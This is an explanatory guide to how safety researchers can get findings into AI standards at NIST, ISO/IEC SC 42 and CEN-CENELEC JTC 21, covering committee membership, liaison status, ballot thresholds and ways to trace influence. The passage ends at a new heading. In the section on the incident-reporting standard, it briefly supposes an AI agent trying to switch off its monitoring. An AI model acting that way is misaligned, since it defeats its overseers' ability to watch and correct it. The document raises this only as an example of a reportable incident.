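# How safety researchers can contribute to AI standards at NIST, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, and which routes have changed published text

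## The three bodies, their documents and how to tell whether research reached the text

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to name, measure, test or manage something. AI standards and related guidance cover matters such as how a company should assess a system's risks before release and how a tester should check that the system still works when its inputs are noisy or hostile. Much of this text comes from three bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is its European counterpart, a joint committee of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC).

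Safety researchers care about the wording of standards mainly because companies may run the test a standard prescribes even if their engineers never read a research paper. How researchers can get a finding into that wording depends on the body, because NIST, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC admit different people. The three also leave very different amounts of evidence about who changed what.

### NIST, and why its newest documents say "SI"

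NIST has no members and holds no votes on its guidance. Its staff write the documents, usually publish a draft for comment, and decide themselves what to keep. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide deck from March 2026, distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that agencies write for private actors from standards in the strict sense. For the latter it uses ISO's definition, a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". By that definition, NIST's best-known AI document, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, is guidance rather than a standard, and no company has to follow it. It can still gain weight when standards cite it, and according to the slides, some consensus standards refer to it explicitly.

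The two parts of NIST that matter most here are the Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the standards work, and a centre that tests advanced models. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy. Its web page now gives its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tasks listed there include writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

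The latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). It defines SI by reference to the existing statutory definition of AI, so the term covers the same systems and does not carry the older sense of an intellect beyond the human (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). "AI" here covers whatever NIST now calls SI.

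NIST's titles and series numbers are no longer consistent, which makes its documents harder to trace. Its news list has the report AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release, on the same page as a draft numbered SP 2400-801. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces that draft, which covers how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The agency's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old name, so a search of NIST's site needs both "AI" and "super intelligence".

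### SC 42 and JTC 21

SC 42 dates from 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, and each has one vote. An individual researcher cannot be a member, but she can take part in two ways. She can join her country's mirror committee, which sends experts to the drafting groups and decides how the country votes, or she can work through an organisation with liaison status, which can send experts and submit comments but cannot vote. According to the committee's ISO page, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the secretariat, and the working documents are open only to people with a user account. This restriction hides most of the record of who asked for what.

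SC 42 produces consensus standards. Consensus here means broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity, with no important party sustaining an objection on a substantial point. The committee's flagship standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work (policies, responsibilities, internal checks). Dozens of others cover terminology, data, testing and other topics. All are voluntary, but a buyer can write one into a contract and a regulator can refer to one in a rule.

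NIST contributes to SC 42. It describes government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many in the American standards system. Its staff have worked on standards for testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and one of them edits a standard on the data format for AI incident reports. NIST is also trying out zero drafts, preliminary texts that it offers to standards bodies as a starting point. A finding that enters NIST guidance may therefore also reach standards published by other bodies.

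Whether a researcher can find a standards project to contribute to depends on the subject. NIST worked with outside stakeholders to sort possible topics by readiness. It classed terminology and methods for testing and evaluation as urgent and ready to standardise, and datasets for testing as needing more scientific work first. Interpretability and explainability, which concern what goes on inside a model and how to account for its outputs, need "significant foundational work". If that sorting is a fair guide, a researcher with a better test has several projects to contribute to, but there may be none for a result about a network's internal representations.

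JTC 21 works by rules much like those of SC 42, but it develops standards at the European Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and experts from industry, academia and civil society apply to join through their national standards bodies, according to the Commission. The committee prefers to build on international standards, and agreements between the European and international organisations let it adopt an ISO text in full. However, the Commission judged that ISO/IEC 42001 had different aims and definitions from the quality management system that EU law requires, so it asked for a new European standard, now EN 18286.

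Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers. They monitor whether the text is becoming acceptable to the Commission, but the Commission does not draft it.

### What the AI Act adds

The Commission is interested because European product law depends on standards. According to the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, such laws have set only "essential requirements" since 1985 and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards developed at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act of 2024 follows this pattern. It requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but does not specify which test shows that they are.

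Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, one of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. If the company follows a harmonised standard on robustness that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the software meets the robustness requirement. The European Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the software has to show that it does not conform. The company may ignore the standard, but then it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

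Under the provision reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A robustness standard that does not cover deliberate attacks therefore gives no presumption on that point. A standard with a bad test for deliberate attacks is worse for safety, because a vulnerable system can pass the test and still gain the presumption.

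A CEN and CENELEC standard gains its legal effect when its reference is cited in the Official Journal, not when it is published. The Commission first reviews the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has the reference cited with an annex that maps clauses of the standard to requirements in the law. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

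The request went out in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

The delay helped to postpone the law itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, gives late standards as one reason, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the readiness of the standards, but the final text has fixed dates, as the law firm A&O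 Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out. The duties will therefore begin whether or not JTC 21 has finished. If it has not, the Commission may in certain conditions adopt common specifications of its own under the European Commission's *Article 41*.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter in the Act. Article 40 would allow harmonised standards for them too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. A finding about deception in a frontier model, for example, could therefore enter a harmonised standard only through the rules for high-risk systems, when the model is part of such a system.

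### One finding on its way through a document

In a hypothetical example, a draft's robustness test adds a fixed list of distortions (blur, noise, typing errors) to a system's inputs and records how far accuracy falls. A researcher shows that a developer can train the system on the list, so that it passes with 94 per cent accuracy but drops to 50 per cent when the tester picks distortions from outside the list. One sentence would fix the test by requiring the tester to use distortions that the developer has not seen. Where that sentence can be added depends on how far the document has progressed.

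| Stage | NIST guidance | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Request for information, workshop or plain email | Discussion in national committees and working groups | Commission request, or discussion as in SC 42 |
| Proposal | NIST chooses the topic, sometimes with a concept note | New work item proposal and vote | New work item proposal and vote, often in answer to the Commission |
| Working draft | NIST staff, at times with outside co-authors | Experts from national bodies and liaisons | Experts from national bodies and liaisons |
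| Comment or ballot | Public draft, open to anyone | Ballots, with comments through national bodies | Public enquiry, with comments through national bodies |
| Final text | NIST publishes | Publication, usually after a last vote | Publication, then Commission review and citation |
| Revision | When NIST decides | Periodic review | Periodic review |

At the idea stage, a researcher only needs to tell the people who will choose the topic that developers can train on fixed lists, and does not have to propose wording. At NIST, the researcher can do this by replying to a request for information or giving a talk at a workshop. At ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the researcher has to get the message to someone on a national committee.

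The proposal sets the standard's title and scope, and the scope can exclude a research finding before drafting begins. If the members approve a standard on "robustness to natural variation in inputs", the drafting group can later say, correctly, that a developer gaming the test is out of scope. Outsiders rarely see this happen because the members vote on a short form, and most of the argument about its contents takes place before the vote.

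The repair is probably easiest to make in the working draft, when the clauses aren't settled and only a few people are writing them. A researcher in the working group can propose the missing sentence and defend it in the meeting, while one outside the group can send the paper to a member and hope that they raise it. At NIST the equivalent is to be a co-author, or to have a colleague who is one.

The next stage, commenting on a draft, is what most people think of as participation. A useful comment names the clause, states the objection and supplies replacement text, because the drafters now have to go through every comment and accept, change or reject it (comment resolution). Anyone can comment on a NIST public draft. NIST is taking comments on the uplift document for ninety days, from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027. A comment on an SC 42 or JTC 21 draft goes through a national body,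 whose committee may reword it, merge it with others or leave it out. The clause is also harder to change by this stage. Someone has set a pass mark that assumes a fixed list, another section refers to that pass mark, and a company in the group may have built a tool around both, so correcting one sentence may require three changes elsewhere.

After the last vote, little can change except spelling and layout. JTC 21 is a partial exception because the Commission must still review the published standard. If the Commission finds that the robustness clause falls short of the Act, it can withhold the citation, which gives the committee a strong reason to amend the text. The review has no public comment period, but a researcher can still publish a finding that the clause falls short and write to the officials doing the assessment.

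A finding that misses all these opportunities has to wait until the document is next revised. ISO and IEC review their standards at least every five years. NIST has no such fixed cycle for its guidance, so a revision may come sooner or never. Researchers may use the wait to gather replications and work out an alternative, but companies continue to pass the flawed test in the meantime.

### Four levels of trace

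Suppose the final text does require unseen distortions. Did the researcher's paper cause that? Nobody outside the drafting group can usually be sure, but public evidence comes in better and worse grades. A trace is evidence of this kind, linking a finding to the wording of a published document. From strongest to weakest:

1. The published text cites the work.
2. A comment is on record, and the wording changed afterwards to match it.
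3. The body says that it used the input.
4. Only the contributor says so.

A citation is easy to check and hard to invent, but it may be weak evidence that a paper changed the text. The sentence it supports is better evidence. If the final document keeps the fixed list of distortions and adds a note that some researchers have criticised such lists, the paper has been cited but the test has not changed. Literature reviews can also add citations to papers that had no effect on the conclusions. NIST describes AI 800-4 as drawing on practitioner workshops and a systematic review of the literature, and a systematic review includes papers because they fit its search. Consensus standards contain few citations, mostly to other standards, so a missing citation in an SC 42 text is hardly evidence that research played no part.

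A change that matches what a researcher asked for may have other explanations. Twelve organisations may have asked for unseen distortions, in which case no single one can take the credit. The drafters may already have decided on the change, or a senior reviewer inside NIST may have raised it the same week. Wording can also match because both sides took it from a third source. The phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives" appears in the US statutory definition of AI from 2020 and in ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's terminology standard of 2022. Both very likely took it from the 2019 recommendation on AI by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, so the match doesn't show that SC 42 copied Congress.

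A match between a comment and the revised text is more convincing when it involves an unusual term, a particular threshold, or a correction to an error that only one commenter spotted. It also helps if the body has published how it resolved the comments and why. Checking for a match requires the comments and both versions of the text, which NIST often puts online. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login, so outsiders mostly can't trace changes this way, even if its members did influence the text.

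A standards body's statements come from people who know what happened but also have an interest in appearing open to outside input. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, reports that several new SC 42 projects started from insights at its AI workshops. This may well be true, but JTC 1 doesn't identify the projects or the insights, so no speaker can use the statement to show that their talk led to a project. Lists of acknowledgements have the same weakness, since they commonly thank everyone who commented, including people whose comments the drafters rejected.

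The contributor's own account, whether on a CV, in a blog post or in a report to a funder, ranks last as evidence. People remember the suggestion that succeeded and may not know that several others made it too. Public bodies also report their own contributions. NIST lists fifteen standards projects to which it has contributed, nearly all of them in SC 42, but the list gives topics and doesn't identify any clauses. The entry that names NIST as editor of the incident-reporting standard is stronger evidence than the rest, because someone else can confirm who holds that post.

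The four levels grade how strong the evidence of influence is, not how large the influence was. When a committee's records are closed, the contributor's own claim may be the best evidence possible, even if that person rewrote half a chapter. That claim still ranks below a footnote that cites a paper but had no effect on the standard. An expert who persuades a working group to delete a bad test also leaves no wording to trace.

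## What the ISO/IEC rules allow: national committees, liaisons and proposals for new standards

SC 42 follows the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the common rules for technical committees. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), a single edition takes effect on 5 October 2026 and replaces the older Directives and their supplements. Guides to SC 42 from before that date may give thresholds that no longer apply.

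Under the new edition of the rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), countries vote on standards, which individual experts write. A country can be a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or an observer, which receives the documents and may comment. Researchers still take part through a national standards body or a liaison organisation.

### Getting into a national committee

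Under the Directives, national bodies must take account of all relevant national interests, but each body decides whom to admit. ECOS's *Work stream 5 “Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation”* (2025), a report led by an environmental group, notes that national bodies choose their delegates under their own internal regulations. Conditions of entry, including any fee, therefore differ by country, and a researcher has to ask their own national body first.

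In the United States, the mirror committee is INCITS/Artificial Intelligence, which advises on the American position in SC 42. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists only organisations as participants, including IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin. A researcher at a university or non-profit would probably need their institution to join, so this route is hard for someone working alone.

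The British Standards Institution (BSI) is more open to outsiders. It posts the scope and purpose of proposed standards online, as it did for *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, and accepts comments on drafts through its website or on a template sent by email. People in the UK can therefore comment without a committee seat, but they can't take part in the discussion of their comments.

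Germany's national body, DIN, runs a joint AI committee with its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE, according to DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. Smaller groups follow particular projects, and DIN publishes the name and telephone number of a contact for each. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the group on trustworthiness for red teaming and the group on foundational standards and conformity for incident reporting. A researcher who doesn't check this before joining could easily spend months in a group that never handles the document she cares about.

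Luxembourg's committee had only 28 delegates in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and it offers the country's "market players" privileged access to the work of both SC 42 and JTC 21. One well-prepared person probably has more influence there than in a large national committee, and Luxembourg's vote in SC 42 counts as much as Germany's.

Joining matters partly because it gives researchers access to drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), written for civil society, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national body for details. Researchers who have not joined may see only a project's title and scope until a late draft goes on sale or out for comment.

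Individuals do get registered as experts. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* includes, in the group on foundational standards, an academic from IIT Patna, two people from the non-profit Wadhwani AI and one person in a personal capacity. The last three had said they would contribute to particular standards, but the Bureau noted "No further response" beside each of their names. Under the Directives, the head of a working group, called the convenor, reports inactive national experts. If their country gives no satisfactory answer, they lose their place and cannot return to that group for a year.

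### From a researcher's comment to a country's

A German researcher who wants to correct the robustness test that uses a fixed list of distortions can send the missing sentence to the DIN group. If the group adopts it, DIN submits it to SC 42 as a German comment.

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, countries have their main opportunity to comment on the committee draft, the first version that leaves the working group. They have at least eight weeks to comment. The secretariat then compiles the comments within four weeks, usually for the working group to discuss. The chair can skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree.

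At the next stage, the enquiry, every national body in ISO and IEC may vote, including those that take no part in SC 42. Voting lasts 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Within another 12 weeks, the secretariat must circulate a report containing the comments and an observation on each. The final draft then goes to a six-week vote, during which the rules allow no technical changes. If the researcher's sentence arrives only then, the secretariat records it as "noted for future consideration".

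A comment carries more weight when it comes with a negative vote. A country cannot make a yes vote conditional on a change. If it finds the enquiry draft unacceptable, it must vote no and give technical reasons, and the committee must then make every attempt to resolve the objection. It would therefore help the researcher a lot to persuade the German group that the flaw justifies a no vote, but few national committees are likely to vote no over one sentence, particularly if their own companies are waiting for the standard.

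A committee must respond to every comment, but it can do so with a short refusal, so a response doesn't show whether the committee seriously considered the comment. The leadership also judges whether there is consensus, and under the Directives "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto". The secretariat's reports would be the best evidence of how seriously comments were considered, but they go to national bodies and not to the public.

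Missing the deadline may also mean waiting more than five years for another chance to change the text. The first edition of a standard must be reviewed within five years, but if the committee then confirms the text unchanged, it can set the next review up to 12 years ahead. The committee may start a revision earlier if it sees a need, so the researcher could still ask the national body to press for one.

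### Experts, guests and editors

A researcher in the working group can argue for a sentence before doing so requires a formal comment. P-members and category A liaisons appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity, so the German expert may disagree with the German position in the meeting. SC 42 may cap the number of experts per country. Hosts are not allowed to charge for attendance, and the Directives say that in-person meetings should offer remote participation, so taking part mainly takes time rather than money.

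A researcher with a single finding has a lighter option, because a convenor may invite a guest with relevant expertise to up to two meetings after notifying the guest's national body. The researcher could present the experiment on fixed lists, answer questions and leave the group to write the clause. This requires a convenor who knows about the work and wants it discussed.

The project leader and project editor have more influence over the wording. The project leader manages the document from first draft to publication. Whoever proposes the standard nominates a candidate for project leader, and the committee makes the appointment. The committee may also appoint a member of the group as project editor to keep the text up to date. If it doesn't, the project leader does the editing. An editor must follow the group's instructions, so they have no right to insert a favourite result. But if the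 group agrees only that the test should include "unseen distortions", the editor will usually have to turn that into a requirement that a laboratory can follow.

The Directives list journal articles and original research as possible sources of a standard's content. They also allow committees to circulate contributed material while its owner stays free to use it elsewhere, so a group that offers its test protocol to SC 42 can continue to publish it.

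The rules on publicity make influence harder to trace. Participants may not comment in public on the discussions, or on the positions and contributions of others. An expert who got a clause changed can say what she proposed, but not who opposed it or who else had asked for the same thing, so outsiders lack the details they would need to check her account.

### What a liaison organisation may do

An organisation can take part without going through a national committee if it obtains liaison status. The rights depend on its category:

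| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Non-profits with members worldwide or across a broad region | Intergovernmental organisations | Non-profits with relevant expertise |
| What they see | All relevant committee documents | Committee documents | The work of one working group |
| What they may say | Comment on drafts, attend committee meetings, appoint experts | Comment on drafts, observe meetings | Take full part in the working group |
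| May lead a project | Yes | No | No |
| May propose a new standard | Yes | No | No |

No liaison can vote, but the Directives require committees to treat comments from category A and B liaisons like those of a country. Category A is the most useful and the hardest for a research group to get. The applicant must be a legal entity with an open membership and a process for consulting stakeholders and deciding by consensus. A laboratory of 20 people that publishes under its authors' names has neither an open membership nor such a process.

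Category C also requires a consensus process, and under the Directives, liaison organisations must be multinational, with individuals, companies or countries as members. A small safety non-profit would probably do better to work through a national committee or an existing liaison.

An applicant sends a form to the central office of ISO or IEC, which checks eligibility and consults the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters. If that body objects, the question goes to the technical management board, which oversees all the committees. Otherwise the committee votes, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the application. The committee then reviews the liaison at least once a year. ECOS points out that an organisation has to apply separately to each committee it wants to join.

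ISO's public list of SC 42 liaisons has 26 organisations in category A and three in category C, up from 19 and two in an older count by ISO/IEC JTC 1. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, is the closest to evaluation research. Others with an interest in safety include the Partnership on AI (a non-profit with members from industry and civil society), the engineering association IEEE, the OECD and the Cloud Security Alliance. The list also includes Consumers International and ETUC, which represent people affected by AI systems.

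The category C liaisons are the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Parliament and TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification firms. No government AI safety institute is on the list, nor is any organisation that mainly studies loss of control or deception in advanced models. Their staff can still join SC 42 as national experts. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, took this route in Europe, where its representatives attended a JTC 21 meeting in national delegations, according to ETUC.

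### Proposing a new standard

A finding that fits no current project may need a new one. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a committee can start with an optional step, registering a preliminary work item, which lets a group study a subject or prepare an outline before anyone commits to a standard. This suits topics that are not ready for fixed requirements, such as interpretability. The item lapses if nobody turns it into a formal proposal within 24 months.

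The formal step is a new work item proposal, and the Directives limit who may submit one. The proposer can be a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, a category A liaison or the senior management of ISO and IEC. An individual researcher therefore needs a sponsor, most likely her national body.

The proposer first discusses the idea with the committee's leadership, then fills in a form that justifies the project. The form must name a project leader and suggest a working group. The proposer must attach at least an outline and should make every effort to supply a full first draft. A researcher can contribute a lot at this stage, because a ready test protocol saves the proposer most of the writing and gives the future working group a text to start from. The leadership can add comments to the form and should complete its review within two weeks.

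The P-members then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. The proposal is accepted if two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and at least four of those in favour name experts to do the work. The minimum rises to five if the committee has more than 16 P-members. This almost certainly applies to SC 42, because its April 2026 meeting in Singapore was to bring together representatives of more than 35 countries, according to the news site InDiplomacy (2026).

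Suppose a committee with 36 P-members votes on a proposed standard on testing with unseen distortions. Eighteen countries vote in favour, eight vote against with a justification, three vote against without one, and seven abstain. Abstentions and negative votes without a justification don't count, which leaves 26 votes. The proposal needs two-thirds of these and wins with 18, or 69 per cent. If the other three opponents had justified their votes, the proposal would have received 18 of 29 votes, or 62 per cent, and lost.

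The proposal can still fail for lack of experts. Suppose four of the 18 supporters name experts, and one of them names three people. A country that abstained offers two more. Only countries that voted in favour count, however many experts each one names, so the total is four and the proposal fails. The proposer then has two weeks to ask for an extra four-week ballot. If one more of the 18 supporters names an expert during that ballot, the committee accepts the project.

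For a specialised safety topic, finding experts in five countries may be harder than winning the vote. Most delegates can agree that a test for deceptive behaviour would be useful, but a country must also have someone who understands the subject and will attend meetings for two or three years. Before the ballot opens, a researcher could ask co-authors and colleagues abroad to approach their national bodies. If the knowledge exists in only a few countries, the committee may ask the technical management board to accept experts from fewer than five.

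Other types of document have a lower threshold. A technical report needs only a simple majority to start, though it also needs experts from the same number of countries. It can describe the state of the art but cannot contain requirements. A Publicly Available Specification lets a committee adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, if the market urgently needs it. The chair can start the eight-week ballot, and a simple majority approves the text. The specification may contain requirements and lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. In principle, this is the quickest way for an evaluation group with a finished protocol to have ISO and IEC publish it.

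Outsiders can at least see new proposals. A monthly list from ISO (2026) gives the title and stage of new work items, with target dates where the committee has set them. A researcher who finds a relevant title can write to the national body while the vote is still open.

### The SC 42 projects closest to safety research

SC 42 already has several projects on subjects that safety researchers study. The latest public listings, most of them from June to August 2026, put the main ones at an early stage:

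| Project | Type | Latest public stage | Route still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42119-7, red teaming | Technical specification | Registered project, August 2026 | Working group, then ballot |
| 42119-8, quality assessment of generative text systems | Technical specification | Working group draft, June 2026 | Working group, then ballot |
| 25870, data elements for incident reports | International standard | Working group draft, June 2026 | Working group, committee draft, enquiry |
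| 25568, risks in generative AI | Technical specification | Under development, July 2026 | National committee or working group |
| Terms for agentic AI, in 22989 and 23053 | Amendments | Planned, November 2025 | National committee |

A technical specification can contain requirements, like a standard, but the Directives require only a working draft and one eight-week ballot before publication. The committee draft is optional and there is no enquiry, so a researcher who waits for a public consultation on red teaming may find that none takes place.

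An earlier part of the same series shows the pace. Voting on 42119-2, an overview of AI testing, ran from 9 June to 4 August 2025 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, 2025). The finished document came out in November, and ISO sells it for 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). Comments in such a ballot can still lead to technical changes. ANSI's web store lists a second final draft of the next part, *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (ANSI, 2026). The current rules require another ballot when a specification needs technical changes after the first, so the first ballot probably led to such changes. The listing doesn't show whose comments prompted them.

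The red-teaming project dates from April 2025. It covers terminology, the choice of attack vectors, and how to plan and carry out an assessment, according to the Serbian standards institute's (ISS) entry *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. Under the new Directives, a project lapses if it hasn't reached its final vote within 36 months. If the 36 months start at registration, this one has until April 2028. Researchers still have time to join, but the text will get harder to change well before then.

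The project on generative text systems builds on the red-teaming document and treats safety as part of quality. Its link to research is unusually clear because the purpose statement in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* cites joint tests by AI safety institutes, a Japanese guide to red teaming, and the evaluation tools Inspect and Moonshot. The proposal came from Singapore. InDiplomacy presented it as new in April 2026, but ETUC had listed the project as under development in November 2025. According to ISO, a working group had prepared a draft by June 2026. Because the citations are in a proposal, they do not yet show that research has changed a published text.

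A standard's scope can limit what researchers are able to add to it, as the standard on incident reporting shows. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25870* restricts that standard to incidents "that have occurred", and according to ISO the working group had a draft by June 2026. Garris's slides for a NIST workshop, *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, contrast the workshop's broad interest in emerging types of incident with the standard's narrow focus on incidents related to harm. If a researcher wanted companies to report an AI agent's failed attempt to switch off its monitoring, the group could reply that the case is out of scope because nobody came to harm. Widening the scope would take a two-thirds vote of the P-members, so the best time to argue for including such cases was before the project's registration in July 2025.

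The working group on trustworthiness is responsible for guidance on risks in generative AI. Portail Qualité still listed the guidance as under development in July 2026. A researcher can offer text through a national expert in that group, but there may be few formal opportunities to comment because the guidance is another technical specification.

The amendments on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, would add terms to SC 42's basic vocabulary and to its framework for machine learning. If the vocabulary defines an agent too narrowly, later standards that use the term may leave out systems that researchers worry about. The Directives open only the amended parts of a document to comment, so a researcher can't use an amendment to challenge an older definition elsewhere in the text. According to ETUC, members had approved amendments on generative AI to both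 documents by December 2025. The rules allow two amendments before a new edition, so the ones on agents could be the last before SC 42 has to publish new editions of both documents.

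## What the CEN-CENELEC rules allow, and how the AI Act deadline changed them

JTC 21's rules resemble SC 42's, but more kinds of organisation have a right to a seat, and Commission officials check the texts against the AI Act during drafting. In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional rules to speed up the delayed AI Act standards. These rules affect how long a researcher's comment can still change a text.

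### Who can draft, comment and vote

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Only these members vote. A researcher in one of the 34 countries can choose among four routes:

| Route | Drafting | Commenting | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| National delegation | Yes, in a working group | At every stage | Through the national body |
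| Annex III organisation | Yes, through its experts in working groups | At every stage, plus a formal opinion | No |
| Liaison or partner organisation | May submit text, but mostly observes | Yes, on drafts | No |
| Public enquiry | No | Once, through the national body | No |

The national route starts in the country's mirror committee. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, a guide from the European consumer organisation for standards, a member of that committee can ask the national body to nominate her for JTC 21 or one of its working groups. The working groups write the text and the full committee takes the main decisions, so a working group seat is more useful to someone who wants to correct a clause. Membership of the mirror committee can also lead to participation in SC 42.

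EU law gives a special role in standardisation to four European organisations: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. They are called "Annex III organisations" after an annex to the EU's standardisation regulation, not the AI Act's own Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. They can send experts to the committee and its working groups, and can give an opinion on whether CEN and CENELEC should adopt a draft. ETUC (2026) describes the right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth".

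Their seats in the working groups probably matter more. SBS provides the convenor of Working Group 2, which handles the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the work, according to the European Commission. A researcher who studies harm to consumers could join ANEC's working group on digital society, which briefs those experts. In 2025 ANEC also formed and trained a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries to follow the AI standards. Working through ANEC suits research on unfair credit decisions better than research on attacks against industrial control systems.

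An organisation can also work with JTC 21 directly under CEN-CENELEC Guide 25, by applying to become a liaison to the committee or a partner of CEN and CENELEC as a whole. ANEC says both may attend meetings, read working documents, submit technical contributions and comment on drafts. Partners are also invited to general assemblies, which a researcher with one finding has little need to attend. The conditions include technical expertise, representativeness or both, which seems looser than ISO's requirement of open membership and a consensus process.

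ETUC reported that COBALT, an EU-funded project on cybersecurity certification, had obtained liaison status with JTC 21 by February 2026. A safety research project with EU funding could try the same, although the status would be of little use if the project were about to end.

Public enquiry requires the least commitment. Anyone in a member country with an interest in the draft can comment through the national body without joining it, but ETUC warns that national deadlines can fall before the European one. Reading the draft may also cost money. For example, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft on human oversight, is priced from €105.20. ANEC has produced a fundamental rights checklist for civil society groups to use when commenting.

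The two longer routes take a lot of time. ANEC advises organisations to secure funding for the work and suggests national ministries, private foundations and the EU's StandICT programme as possible sources. It also notes that the standards organisations ETSI and IEEE accept direct members. But the Commission addressed its request for AI standards only to CEN and CENELEC, so text written elsewhere can influence the AI Act standards only indirectly.

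Participants must accept limits on what they can publish. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions, but may continue to use their own material as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the joint work. A group that wants its test protocol to stay freely available should settle this before submitting it. The code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who else attended a meeting, and working documents should stay inside the committee. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The lack of openness led to a complaint, and then to the European Ombudsman's request that the Commission make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

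### The Task Group on Inclusiveness and the Fundamental Rights Agency

SBS and ETUC started the Task Group on Inclusiveness in January 2023. The group, which doesn't write standards, meets monthly. An ETUC representative chairs it, and someone from ANEC recently became co-chair. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, the group recommends ways to widen participation, proposes indicators that the working groups can use to judge their own practice, and collects suggestions from people new to standards.

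Its newsletter, which ETUC distributes, is the most useful thing it produces for an outsider. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers by early 2026, up from a little over 100 in 2024. It lists the stage of each draft and often the dates of meetings and ballots, which are otherwise hard to find without a committee login. A researcher who learns from it that a draft will go to enquiry in two months still has time to approach a national committee.

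The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has a separate arrangement with CEN and CENELEC, a memorandum of understanding signed in 2026 on cooperation in JTC 21. FRA intends to contribute its research findings. This is the clearest formal channel from research to the European AI standards, but it is limited to one agency and one field. It may help legal scholars and social scientists whose work FRA uses, but probably not researchers who test models for deception. FRA, CEN and CENELEC also hold three of the five permanent seats on the AI Act's advisory forum, which is to advise the Commission and the member states' AI board.

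### How the Commission affects a text it does not write

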